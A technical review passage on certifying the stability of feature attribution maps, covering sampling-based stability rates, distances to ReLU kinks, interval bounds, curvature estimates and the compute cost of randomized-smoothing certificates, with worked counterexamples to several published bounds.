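In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure how many additions of features leave the prediction unchanged, instead of requiring that all of them do. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognises a sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". This one set of patches rules out a guarantee for all additions of three patches, even if nearly all the other sets leave the prediction unchanged.

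Let $\Delta_r$ contain every set of visible features that consists of the selected ones and at most $r$ others. The stability rate is

$$\tau_r=\Pr_{S\sim\Delta_r}\big[\text{the prediction from }S\text{ equals the prediction from the selected features}\big],$$

where $S$ is drawn uniformly from $\Delta_r$. An explanation is hard stable, which is another name for incrementally stable, if $\tau_r=1$. On the DebugML blog, the researchers show two similar-looking explanations of one image with very different rates. At $r=2$, the rate is 0.37 for the patches that LIME selected and 0.76 for those selected by Shapley values.

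To estimate the rate, the certifier draws $N$ sets at random and counts how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=\eta=0.1$, 150 samples are enough for any model, number of features or radius. The result doesn't require smoothing the model, so it applies to the classifier people use.

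Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify hard stability by sampling. If at least $\ln\eta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ samples all agree, which is 22 samples for $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.1$, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of the possible additions change the prediction. This is still a form of soft stability. With 49 of 196 patches selected, there are 10,879 ways to add at most two others, so more than a thousand of these additions could change the prediction, and someone choosing patches deliberately needs to find only one of them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

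The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 tweets from the TweetEval dataset. On images, LIME and Shapley values had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random selection. On tweets, the methods had similar stability rates.

The guarantees remained non-trivial at radii where MuS could certify nothing. However, the plots for MuS show the share of images for which every addition is safe, a much stricter test than the share of additions that are safe. Even so, MuS was sometimes competitive for RoBERTa at small radii, though only with seven eighths of the words hidden on average.

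Jin and colleagues report results up to a radius of 100 patches, but under uniform sampling, a set in $\Delta_{100}$ rarely has 100 added patches. There are far more ways to choose about 74 of the 147 patches outside the selection than to choose 100, so nearly all samples add between 55 and 92. Raising the radius from 100 to 147 would therefore hardly change the rate. Sampling sets with exactly $r$ added patches, which they mention as an alternative, would show the effect of larger additions.

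### Why mild masking may help

The method works without smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that masking with $\lambda\ge1/2$ often raised the stability rate, especially for the two ResNets. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually, probably because their training involved random masking.

To explain the improvement, they write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for every set $T$ of features. A term counts only when all features in $T$ are visible. Random masking multiplies it by $\lambda^{|T|}$, the probability that all these features remain visible, so terms that depend on many features shrink the most. The resulting bound uses $\gamma$, the distance to the decision boundary, and $Q$, the total size of the terms that the new features can switch on. They conclude that if the original model's stability rate is at least $1-Q/\gamma$, the rate after smoothing is at least $1-\lambda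 Q/\gamma$.

The published $Q$ leaves out terms that involve both selected and added features. Consider a model that returns 1 if features $a$ and $b$ are both visible and 0 otherwise. If only $a$ is selected, adding $b$ changes the output from 0 to 1. The model's only term is the one for the pair, which the proof omits, so $Q=0$ and the bound implies perfect stability. At $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the true stability rate is one half, since one of the two possible sets contains $b$.

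Including every term that contains at least one added feature repairs the proof. Each of these terms still shrinks by a factor of at least $\lambda$, so the result keeps the same form with a larger $Q$. But the theorem also uses the same $\gamma$ before and after smoothing. In the two-feature model, masking lowers the largest output from 1 to $\lambda^2$, so the distance to the boundary may also shrink. If it shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$, the theoretical gain disappears, and only the measurements support mild masking.

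## Bounds from analysing the network itself

The raw gradient of a ReLU network usually has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at every kink. For example, the gradient of $|x|$ changes by 2 between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, which is 1,000 times the distance between them, and this ratio grows without limit as the two points move closer together.

Smoothing blurs the kinks with noise. One can instead analyse the network's weights, and so certify the raw gradient map with no sampling error. The analysis can prove that no allowed perturbation reaches a kink, replace the kinks with smooth curves and bound their curvature, or compute the range of values each gradient entry can take.

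### The distance to the nearest kink

Let $z_j(x)$ be the value that enters the $j$-th ReLU of a network, in whichever layer it sits. The ReLU is on if this value is positive and off if it is negative. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculated how far the input can move before the first ReLU switches:

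$$R=\min_j\frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2}.$$

This holds because, as the input moves from $x$ along a straight line, every $z_j$ is linear until some ReLU switches. Until then, its gradient stays $\nabla z_j(x)$, so it changes by at most $\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2$ per unit of distance and can reach zero only after a distance of at least $|z_j(x)|/\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2$. The argument also covers deep layers, because no ReLU in an earlier layer has switched yet.

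Take a network with two ReLUs,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2-3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-3x_2-3),$$

at the input $x=(1,\,0.5)$. The first ReLU receives $z_1=2$ and is on. The second receives $z_2=-0.5$ and is off. Both weight vectors have length 5, so the distances are $2/5=0.4$ and $0.5/5=0.1$, and the certified radius is 0.1. Within it the gradient is exactly $(3,4)$. Just beyond it, in the direction $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, the second ReLU turns on and the gradient jumps to $(7,1)$. The most important feature is now the first instead of the second.

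For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the sum of the absolute gradient entries replaces the Euclidean length, so the radius here is $0.5/7\approx0.071$. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) independently derived the same kind of radius in work on stable predictions.

The radius is the exact distance to the first ReLU switch, but only a lower bound on the distance at which the map changes noticeably. If the second ReLU had an output weight of 0.001 instead of 1, switching it on would change the gradient only from $(3,4)$ to $(3.004,\,3.997)$, but the certified radius would still be 0.1. The result applies only to the class score before softmax, because the gradient of a probability varies even where the scores are linear. It does not cover integrated gradients, whose path from the baseline usually crosses many linear regions.

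### Certified radii on MNIST

In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured the radius for an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 300 ReLUs each. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the median over the test images was 0.0006, which is less than a sixth of one grey level in a single pixel.

They then trained the network to have larger linear regions. Maximising $R$ directly is awkward because it depends on one ReLU at a time and has a gradient norm in the denominator. Their loss function instead adds a penalty averaged over all $N$ ReLUs,

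$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_j\Big[\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2^2+C\max\big(0,\,1-|z_j(x)|\big)\Big],$$

where the first term makes each $z_j$ change more slowly and the second pushes it away from zero. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and to 0.0297 at 97%. A perturbation of length 0.0297 can change one pixel by about seven and a half grey levels, or all 784 pixels by about a quarter of a level each.

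Larger regions also make maps less specific, because any two images in the same linear region have identical gradient maps for a given class score. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test images had its own region. In the network with the largest radii, the images fell into 8,523 regions, some of which contained both ones and sevens.

The calculation needs the gradient of every ReLU's input. Lee and colleagues froze the on-off pattern, which makes the network linear, and then fed in a zero vector and one unit vector per input value. This gave them all the gradients without backpropagation and made a training step on MNIST about 12 times faster. Estimating the penalty from three input values reduced the time to roughly twice that of ordinary training.

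For colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels from the Caltech-256 collection, they found that the exact radius took too much computation, so they searched for damaging perturbations of at most 8/256 per colour value instead. The median of the largest changes they found, measured as the sum of absolute differences between gradient entries, was 1,047 with their training and 1,118 without it, a small improvement. The certificate is also limited by the number of ReLUs in the network, because $R$ depends on whichever ReLU is closest to switching and tends to shrink as more are added.

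### Smooth activations and the largest Hessian

Softplus, $s(z)=\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, is a smooth version of the ReLU. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the rise steeper. A network built from softplus units has a Hessian $H$ everywhere, and integrating it along the perturbation gives the exact change in the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt .$$

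For every perturbation of length up to $\rho$, it follows that

$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\|_2\;\le\;\rho\,\max_{\|\delta'\|_2\le\rho}\|H(x+\delta')\|_2 ,$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the most that $H$ can stretch a vector. The maximum runs over the whole ball, because a network may be flat at $x$ and sharply curved a short distance away.

With one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\,s(w_j^\top x+b_j)$, the Hessian is $\sum_ja_j\,s''(z_j)\,w_jw_j^\top$. The second derivative $s''$ peaks at $\beta/4$, where $z=0$, so

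$$\|H\|_2\le\frac\beta4\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2^2 .$$

In the two-ReLU example, the weight vectors are perpendicular, so their contributions do not add up and the maximum is $25\beta/4$. The table applies this to perturbations of length up to 0.1 from $x=(1,\,0.5)$. It also includes the estimate from the Hessian at $x$ alone, which ignores the rest of the ball.

| $\beta$ | Estimate from the Hessian at $x$ | Largest actual change | Bound from the largest Hessian |
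|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 6.25 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.50 | 62.5 |

The bound is nearly exact at $\beta=1$ but vacuous at $\beta=100$, where it exceeds 7.1, a distance that no two gradients of this network can exceed. It becomes loose because it assumes the highest curvature along the whole path, while a steep softplus has nearly all of its curvature in a narrow strip around the ReLU's kink.

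A low $\beta$ gives a good bound, but the attribution map differs from that of the ReLU network. At $\beta=1$ the gradient at $x$ is $(4.15,\,2.39)$, so the first feature ranks higher, whereas in the ReLU network the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the second feature ranks higher. A certificate for the softplus network therefore does not apply to the ReLU network it approximates.

### Intervals through the forward and backward passes

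The kinks and the curvature don't matter if one can compute the range of each gradient entry directly. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) does this with interval arithmetic. The method starts from a box containing all permitted inputs and replaces each number in the computation with an interval certain to contain it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) had used such intervals in the forward pass to certify predictions, and Wicker and colleagues extend them to the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

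In the two-ReLU network, let each input value change by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs lie in $[0.9,\,1.1]$ and $[0.4,\,0.6]$. The forward pass gives $z_1\in[1.3,\,2.7]$ and $z_2\in[-1.2,\,0.2]$.
2. The first ReLU is certainly on, so its slope is 1. The second may be on or off, so its slope lies in $[0,1]$.
3. The backward pass multiplies slopes by weights and adds them up. The first gradient entry lies in $3+[0,1]\times4=[3,7]$, and the second in $4-[0,1]\times3=[1,4]$.

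The real gradient is either $(3,4)$ or $(7,1)$. No input produces $(7,4)$, but the intervals include it because they bound each entry separately, even though one ReLU changes both at once. If the inputs can change by only 0.05, $z_2$ stays below zero and the method returns exactly $(3,4)$.

The resulting box of gradients gives several kinds of certificate. The map can move no further than the Euclidean distance from the original map to the furthest corner of the box, here 5. If one feature's lowest possible score is above another's highest, their order cannot change. An attack that aims for a particular map cannot succeed if even the closest point in the box is too far from that target.

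In deeper networks, the backward pass has to multiply intervals by intervals. For centres $a$ and $b$ and half-widths $r$ and $s$, Wicker and colleagues use the range

$$ab\pm\big(|a|s+r|b|+rs\big).$$

They state that it is exact except when only one of the two intervals is centred at zero, but it is also inexact for $[1,3]\times[1,3]$, where it gives $4\pm5$, or $[-1,9]$, while the true range is $[1,9]$. The bound is still valid but wider than necessary. Multiplying the endpoints in all four combinations gives the exact range. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) bounds input gradients this way, using at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward and backward pass.

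Two of the printed formulas need correcting before use. One assigns the largest product to the lower bound and the smallest to the upper, evidently by mistake. The other is meant to bound the loss function's derivative at the start of the backward pass. It evaluates the derivative with all class scores at their lower ends and then with all at their upper ends. This works for the gradient of a class score but not for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes whose scores both range from 0 to 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 both times, but scores of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.73.

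Interval bounds are loose mainly because they treat related quantities as independent. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always zero, and so is its gradient, but near $x=0$ the method allows each slope to be anything from 0 to 1 and bounds the gradient by $[-1,1]$. These errors grow from layer to layer.

### Intervals over the weights

The same arithmetic works when the weights vary instead of the input. Wicker and colleagues let each weight $w$ change by up to $\gamma|w|$ and bound the gradient for all the resulting models at once.

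In the example, suppose every weight and bias can change by up to 2.5% while the input stays at $(1,\,0.5)$. Then $z_1$ stays between 1.8 and 2.2, and $z_2$ between $-0.71$ and $-0.29$, so neither ReLU switches. The gradient entries lie in $[2.85,\,3.15]$ and $[3.80,\,4.20]$, so the second feature is guaranteed to rank first in all of these models. With changes of up to 10%, the second ReLU may turn on. The intervals widen to $[2.43,\,8.47]$ and $[-0.39,\,4.84]$, which overlap, so the bounds no longer guarantee either order.

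The guarantee holds for one input at a time and only for models inside the box. Wicker and colleagues point out that there is always some model outside the box that corrupts the gradient.

### Training for narrow intervals, and the certified results

For ordinary networks the gradient intervals are usually too wide to prove anything, so Wicker and colleagues add the intervals' total width to the training loss. A width of zero would mean the network is linear throughout the box. In a demonstration with two input features, a strong penalty turned a curved decision boundary into a straight line, which leaves every input with the same gradient map.

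The six test datasets included two tables of personal data, Adult (predicting income) and German Credit (predicting credit rating). The networks for these two had two hidden layers of 256 units each. An attack counted as successful if it put gender among the five features with the largest gradients. Training for narrow intervals was the only method that produced certificates, and it did not reduce accuracy.

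The MNIST experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and a small convolutional network. The attacker aimed to make the gradient map resemble a mask with a 5 × 5 block of ones in a corner and zeros elsewhere. For some fully connected networks, the certificate held even when each pixel could change by its full range, so it covered every possible image. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each 0.01 added to the half-width of the box used in training.

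This test depends on the size of the gradient as well as its location. If the squared differences from the mask are summed, a network whose gradients are always far below 1 passes no matter how its maps change, because no map can match the mask entries that equal 1. If the squared differences are averaged, as the definition in the main text implies, a map of zeros differs from a mask with 25 ones by $25/784\approx0.032$. This is below the threshold of 0.04, so the map of zeros would count as a successful attack.

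A second MNIST test had no target and compared the possible change with the length of the original map. Its threshold was a ratio of 2, which is lenient because reversing the sign of every score moves a map by exactly twice its length.

The other three datasets came from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The perturbations could change each pixel by 0.025, about six grey levels, or each weight by 2.5%. Accuracy fell by 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on skin conditions. On blood cells it fell by 20%, while the share of images with a certificate against input changes rose from 0% to 73%. On the X-rays, the ordinary network resisted the attacks well but had no certificates. Its attribution maps may well have been stable, but the intervals were too wide to confirm it.

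Training for certified predictions also narrows the bounds. On the X-rays, the average width of a gradient interval was 10.2 for the ordinary network and 0.026 for one trained with the 2018 method for robust predictions. Wicker and colleagues report that their own training narrowed the interval by roughly another factor of 100.

The largest networks had just over half a million parameters. The method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, and the intervals become too loose for a network like VGG-16. Exact solvers could give tighter ranges, but the computation they need grows exponentially.

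### Estimates that rely on the curvature at one point

Some published bounds avoid the cost of searching a whole ball by using the curvature at $x$ alone. Wang and Kong did this in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*. For an attribution map $g$ with Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its partial derivatives, the theorem states

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le\xi_{\max}\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

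where $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which $J(x)$ stretches a vector. For gradient maps, $J$ is the Hessian. The theorem assumes that $g$ is linear throughout the ball, in which case $J$ is the same everywhere and the proof is correct. Without the assumption, the right-hand side is only the estimate from the Hessian at $x$ in the table above. At $\beta=10$ the estimate is 0.17, and the map can actually change by 2.47.

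In an appendix, Wang and Kong argue that the second derivative of softplus vanishes as $\beta$ grows. This holds everywhere except at the kink, where the second derivative is $\beta/4$ and grows without limit. As a result, the estimate in the table approaches zero as the network approaches a ReLU network, which would mean perfect stability, while the real change stays at 2.5.

The assumption also failed in their experiments. They attacked networks that had undergone some form of robustness training, and some of the attacked maps lay outside the bound, which could not happen with a proven bound. The share was up to 6.2% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and up to 0.42% on CIFAR-10.

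To remove the exceptions, Wang and Kong multiply the estimate by a correction factor. They move the input by the full distance in the direction that $J(x)$ stretches most and measure the change in the map. The corrected bound is the larger of the estimate and the change from this one attack. It can miss the worst case even in the example, because the direction that $J(x)$ stretches most has no preferred sign. Moving away from the kink at $\beta=10$ changes the map by only 0.03, so the corrected bound would stay at 0.17, although moving the opposite way changes it by 2.47.

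The last step, from distance to angle, correctly allows for a tilted shift, unlike Wang and Kong's later certificate for uniform smoothing.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, aim at the ranking of features instead of distance. Their measure, ranking thickness, averages the gap between two gradient entries along straight lines from $x$ to random neighbours $x'$:

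$$\Theta_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x'}\int_0^1\Big[g_i\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)-g_j\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\Big]\,dt .$$

Thickness is an average over neighbours, so a high value does not rule out an attack. In the two-ReLU network, the second feature leads by 1 inside the linear region and trails by 6 outside it. Only 1.6% of the ball of radius 0.11 around $x$ lies outside the region, so if neighbours are drawn uniformly from that ball, the thickness is above 0.98, almost the full gap of 1. An attacker can still reverse the ranking with a perturbation of length 0.101.

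Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound on thickness, $g_i(x)-g_j(x)$ minus half the radius times $\|\nabla g_i(x)-\nabla g_j(x)\|_2$. It again uses the curvature only at $x$, and it is false as stated. For example, $f(u,v)=\tfrac12+u-\tfrac{10}{3}u^3$ has gradient $(1,0)$ and zero Hessian at the origin, so the bound gives a thickness of at least 1 there. But the first gradient entry is $1-10u^2$, while the second is 0 everywhere. For neighbours at $u=\pm0.4$, the thickness is 0.47 and the first entry is $-0.6$, so the ranking has reversed.

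Taking the largest curvature over the ball repairs the bound and also produces a real certificate. Feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$ for all perturbations shorter than $\rho$ if

$$g_i(x)-g_j(x)\;\ge\;\rho\,\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\|\nabla g_i(x+\delta)-\nabla g_j(x+\delta)\|_2 .$$

For the example network with $\beta=1$, the first feature leads by 1.76 and the maximum on the right is at most 8.84, which certifies the order up to a radius of 0.20. The shortest perturbation that reverses this order has length just under 0.29.

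Chen and colleagues use thickness mainly for training. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (NeurIPS 2024) presents their method, R2ET, which rewards large gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest and penalises the Hessian norm at the training points. They report more stable rankings under attack than with penalties on the Hessian alone. They also derive an upper limit on the number of steps an attacker needs to swap the first pair of features. Raising that limit does not prove that an attack takes longer, which would require a lower limit.

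### Proving the label from the map

Formal verifiers, programs that prove or disprove a stated property of a network, can also test whether a gradient map guarantees a particular label. In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) define saliency-robustness, which holds if every input that produces a certain gradient map receives a certain label. They check it by combining two existing verifiers, Marabou and CROWN. In experiments on synthetic data and MNIST, they found the plain gradient surprisingly effective as evidence for the label.

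This does not limit how much the map can change. Two nearly identical images may have completely different maps, and each map may still guarantee the correct label. A stable map does not guarantee the label either. In Lee and colleagues' MNIST network with the largest linear regions, some ones and sevens had the same gradient for every class score, so the gradient of a fixed class score could not distinguish them.

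## How tight the guarantees are and what they cost

Published certificates use different norms, pixel scales and image sizes, so their radii are hard to compare without converting them to a common unit, such as grey levels per input value. If a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.10 changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image equally, each value changes by $255\times0.10/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.07$ of a grey level. An attack that changes every value by 8 grey levels has an $\ell_2$ length of about 12, roughly 120 times as long.

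### Certified radii in common units

The fourth column of the table spreads each perturbation evenly over the whole input. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it certifies | Largest perturbation | Grey levels per value | Largest network | Noisy copies | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Top-k overlap | $\ell_2$: 0.03 | 0.02 | ResNet-50, 26 million parameters | 8,192 | – |
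| Rényi-Robust-Smooth | Top-k overlap | $\ell_\infty$: 0.02 to 0.04 claimed, proof fails | 5 to 10 claimed | VGG-16, 138 million | 50 | – |
| Pixel certificates | Class of each pixel | $\ell_2$: 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.14 | VGG-11, 133 million | 100 | – |
| Uniform smoothing | Cosine similarity | $\ell_2$: 0.5 to 2.0 claimed, below 0.012 after correction | below 0.008 | ResNet-50, 26 million | 100,000 | 15 seconds |
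| Distance to the nearest kink | Exact gradient | $\ell_2$: 0.0006 to 0.03 (medians) | 0.005 to 0.27 | MNIST network, 0.5 million | none | – |
| Gradient intervals | Range of each gradient entry | $\ell_\infty$: 0.025 | 6.4 | Small networks, 0.5 million | none | – |

The corrected figure for uniform smoothing comes from requiring the two balls of noise to overlap by more than half. For the largest ball that Wang and Kong tested on ImageNet, with radius 3.5, this limits the perturbation to $1.35\times3.5/388\approx0.012$, even if all the noisy maps are identical.

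Comparing radii also requires knowing the pixel scale. Levine and colleagues give their ImageNet radius for pixel values from 0 to 1 but measure their CIFAR-10 and MNIST attacks in standard deviations of pixel intensity. An MNIST standard deviation is about 0.31, so their attack of size 10 is about 3.1 long on the 0-to-1 scale. Anani and colleagues do not state a scale. If they added the noise after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which divides pixel values by about 0.226, their radii would shrink to 0.02–0.05.

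The largest smoothing radius on ImageNet is smaller than some routine processing errors. Resizing a photograph produces fractional grey levels, and rounding them to whole levels changes each value by up to half a level. Together, these rounding errors have an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.44, twice the largest certified radius and four times the default of 0.10. The guarantee would therefore not cover the difference between the rounded and unrounded copies of a photograph.

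Gradient intervals cover almost 100 times as much change per value as the default pixel certificate, on 28 × 28 pixel images and networks that Wicker and colleagues trained specifically for narrow intervals.

### Where the slack comes from

A certificate can be looser than the true worst case because its proof assumes an unrealistically bad function, because the certifier has only a finite sample, or because converting the result to another norm weakens the bound. More computation reduces only the sampling error.

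The worst-case function matters most when a certificate covers many features at once. Suppose 1,000 swaps in the ranking each depend on a different direction in input space, all perpendicular to one another. If a perturbation of length $r$ is enough for any one swap, making all of them takes a perturbation of length $\sqrt{1000}\,r\approx32r$. The pairwise test still certifies only up to $r$, because it does not rule out a single direction producing every swap. Exact averages would not change this, since the directions cannot be determined from them.

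A tighter bound needs more information about the network. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses local Lipschitz continuity to derive a new certified radius for classifiers, but not for attribution maps.

Sampling error is easier to calculate. The table below uses noise of $\sigma=0.15$ and the pixel certificates' accepted risk of $2\times10^{-8}$ per pixel. Its second column gives the margin $c$ that Levine and colleagues subtract from an ImageNet score at 95% confidence. The third gives the radius for a pixel that ranks in the top $K$% in 95% of the copies, if the certifier calculates a radius for each pixel instead of fixing a threshold. The last column gives that radius for a unanimous vote.

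| Noisy copies | Margin $c$ | Radius with 95% agreement | Radius with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.279 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | no limit |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 8,192 more than doubles the radius of the typical stable pixel in the third column. A further twelvefold increase adds about 5%. Beyond a few thousand copies, extra sampling mainly helps pixels on which almost all copies agree, and even their radius stays less than a twentieth of the length of the 8-level attack.

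Converting between norms weakens the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 388 on ImageNet, if the attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but loses nothing if the limit is $\ell_2$. For smoothing methods, the dimension limit described earlier rules out a general proof that avoids this loss. Interval methods start from the $\ell_\infty$ box and need no conversion, which partly explains their large figure in the first table.

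### Which map the attack has to target

A certificate and an attack bound the worst-case change from both sides only if both concern the same map. Liu and colleagues' transferred attack is weak evidence about the worst case for their smoothed maps, because they never searched for perturbations that damage the average over noise.

Attacking the smoothed map directly takes far more computation because the attacker has to differentiate the average of many noisy maps, which requires second derivatives of the network. Wang and Kong did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 300 noisy copies at each of 200 steps, so one attack differentiates 60,000 base maps. They ran no attacks on ImageNet because they believed attribution attacks do not scale to large images.

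Levine and colleagues also attacked smoothed maps on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they only computed certificates. Anani and colleagues report no attacks. The ImageNet radii in the first table therefore can't be compared with direct attacks, and the size of the gap there is unknown.

Two estimates of a smoothed map differ even when the input is the same, because each uses different noise. With few noisy copies, this difference can look like damage from an attack. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, doubling the copies from 15 to 30 raised the overlap by about five percentage points against the same attack. Comparing two independently sampled maps of the clean image would show how much of the lost overlap is due to sampling, but they do not report this comparison.

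### The cost of one certificate

A smoothing certificate takes roughly as much compute as one base map multiplied by the number of noisy copies. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, equivalent to about three forward passes because a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Integrated gradients with 50 steps take 50 gradients, or the equivalent of about 150 forward passes. RISE, in the version that Anani and colleagues used, takes 6,000 forward passes, one for each mask.

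*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet prediction with Cohen and colleagues' method, using up to 100,000 noisy copies of the image on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 hours. Each forward pass takes 1.1 milliseconds, and at that speed one attribution map would take the following times.

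| Noisy copies | Gradient | Integrated gradients, 50 steps | RISE, 6,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 17 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 8,192 | 27 seconds | 23 minutes | 15 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.5 minutes | 4.6 hours | 7.6 days |

Newer graphics cards are several times faster, but the ratios stay the same. Liu and colleagues warn that earlier settings may take hours per map on large images. That estimate is too high for gradients with 8,192 copies but about right for integrated gradients on a slower network such as VGG-16.

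The choice of base map can affect the amount of computation more than the number of copies does. Of the two methods that Anani and colleagues recommend, LRP needs only about as much computation as a gradient, roughly 2,000 times less than RISE. LRP is missing as an option for the transformer.

Wang and Kong, who certify integrated gradients, report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image with ResNet-50 on an RTX 3090 and state a default of 100,000 copies. These figures are inconsistent. ResNet-50 needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per forward pass, so 100,000 copies with 50 steps each would take more than 14 minutes even at the card's theoretical peak of about 142 trillion operations per second. At the reference speed, 15 seconds is enough for about 90 copies, and a card three times as fast could process 270. The reported time would fit the 300 copies they used for attacked maps much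 better than the 100,000 they give for certificates.

Among methods that don't use sampling, Lee and colleagues' calculation of the distance to the nearest kink takes one forward pass per input value plus one more, which is 785 passes for an MNIST image and 150,529 for an ImageNet image. At the reference speed, the ImageNet calculation would take almost three minutes. Interval bounds take only a few passes, but the network needs special training first.

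### The price of more noise

Raising $\sigma$ is the easiest way to increase a radius, since $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ for a pixel certificate. With the default threshold of $\tau=0.75$, covering an attack of 8 grey levels per value would require noise with a standard deviation of 18, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. An attack of 2 grey levels would still require 4.5, and either amount of noise would destroy the image.

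Smaller increases in $\sigma$ also have a drawback, because the smoothed map describes how the network behaves on noisy inputs around the image. For example, the one-feature function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a plain gradient of 0 at $x=2$, but its smoothed gradient there is 0.02 for $\sigma=0.5$, 0.16 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.31 for $\sigma=2$, because more of the noisy inputs fall below 1, where the slope is 1. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, the smoothed gradient approaches one half for every input, so in the limit it is perfectly stable but no longer depends on $x$.

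Measurements on real images are consistent with this. When Liu and colleagues raised the noise from 0.1 to 0.15, the overlap under their transferred attack rose from 65.6% to 72.0%. Anani and colleagues used more noise to obtain larger radii, and at those radii the localisation of most last-layer activation methods on ResNet-18 fell below chance, with only CAM and Grad-CAM staying above it.

A stricter threshold and more noisy copies can give the same radius with less noise. Anani and colleagues reach a radius of 0.17 by raising $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.25. They could reach it at $\sigma=0.15$ with a threshold of 0.87, but this would take at least 127 copies even for a pixel with a unanimous vote, and they used 100. A stricter threshold makes the certifier abstain more often, but it doesn't damage the image further. It may also improve the map, since raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75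 improved localisation for every method except the activation methods at the input layer.

Another option is to train the network on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it, so that it handles noise better. The certificate then applies to the retrained network or the combined system. If people still use the original network for predictions, the certified map explains a different model. A denoiser also adds running time for every noisy copy.

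The mismatch disappears in one case. The gradient of a smoothed function equals the average of the gradients,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E[f(x+\epsilon)]=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)],$$

so if the deployed model already averages its scores over Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad is exactly that model's input gradient. This doesn't extend to sparsified maps, which discard the sizes of the gradients before averaging.

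### Cheaper certificates for predictions

Recent work on how much computation smoothing requires deals almost entirely with predictions. For text classifiers, *AdaptDel* (2025) removes a larger share of the words from longer inputs, which shortens the texts the network processes. Its certifier still makes 5,000 forward passes per input. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), existing speed-ups still need extensive sampling or extra assumptions about training. Its own method is meant to work on a network after training.

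Park and colleagues also describe methods that stop sampling early or give easy inputs fewer copies. These would save less for pixel maps, because each noisy copy supplies a vote for all 50,176 pixels, and the certifier must keep sampling until it has decided every pixel it is meant to decide.

Their own method, RRISE, moves the sampling to a preparation phase. They record how a classifier labels many noisy copies of each training image, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these proportions from the clean image. On separate images, they measure how far the surrogate overestimates the top proportion and choose a safety margin $\delta$ that covers nearly all of these errors. For a new image, the radius is

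$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta),$$

where $q$ is the surrogate's estimate. One forward pass replaces up to 10,000, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. The preparation pays for itself after about 100,000 queries.

RRISE gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary smoothing, which gives a high-probability guarantee for each individual image, including one that an attacker has already altered. RRISE's guarantee holds only on average over images from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it does not cover altered images.

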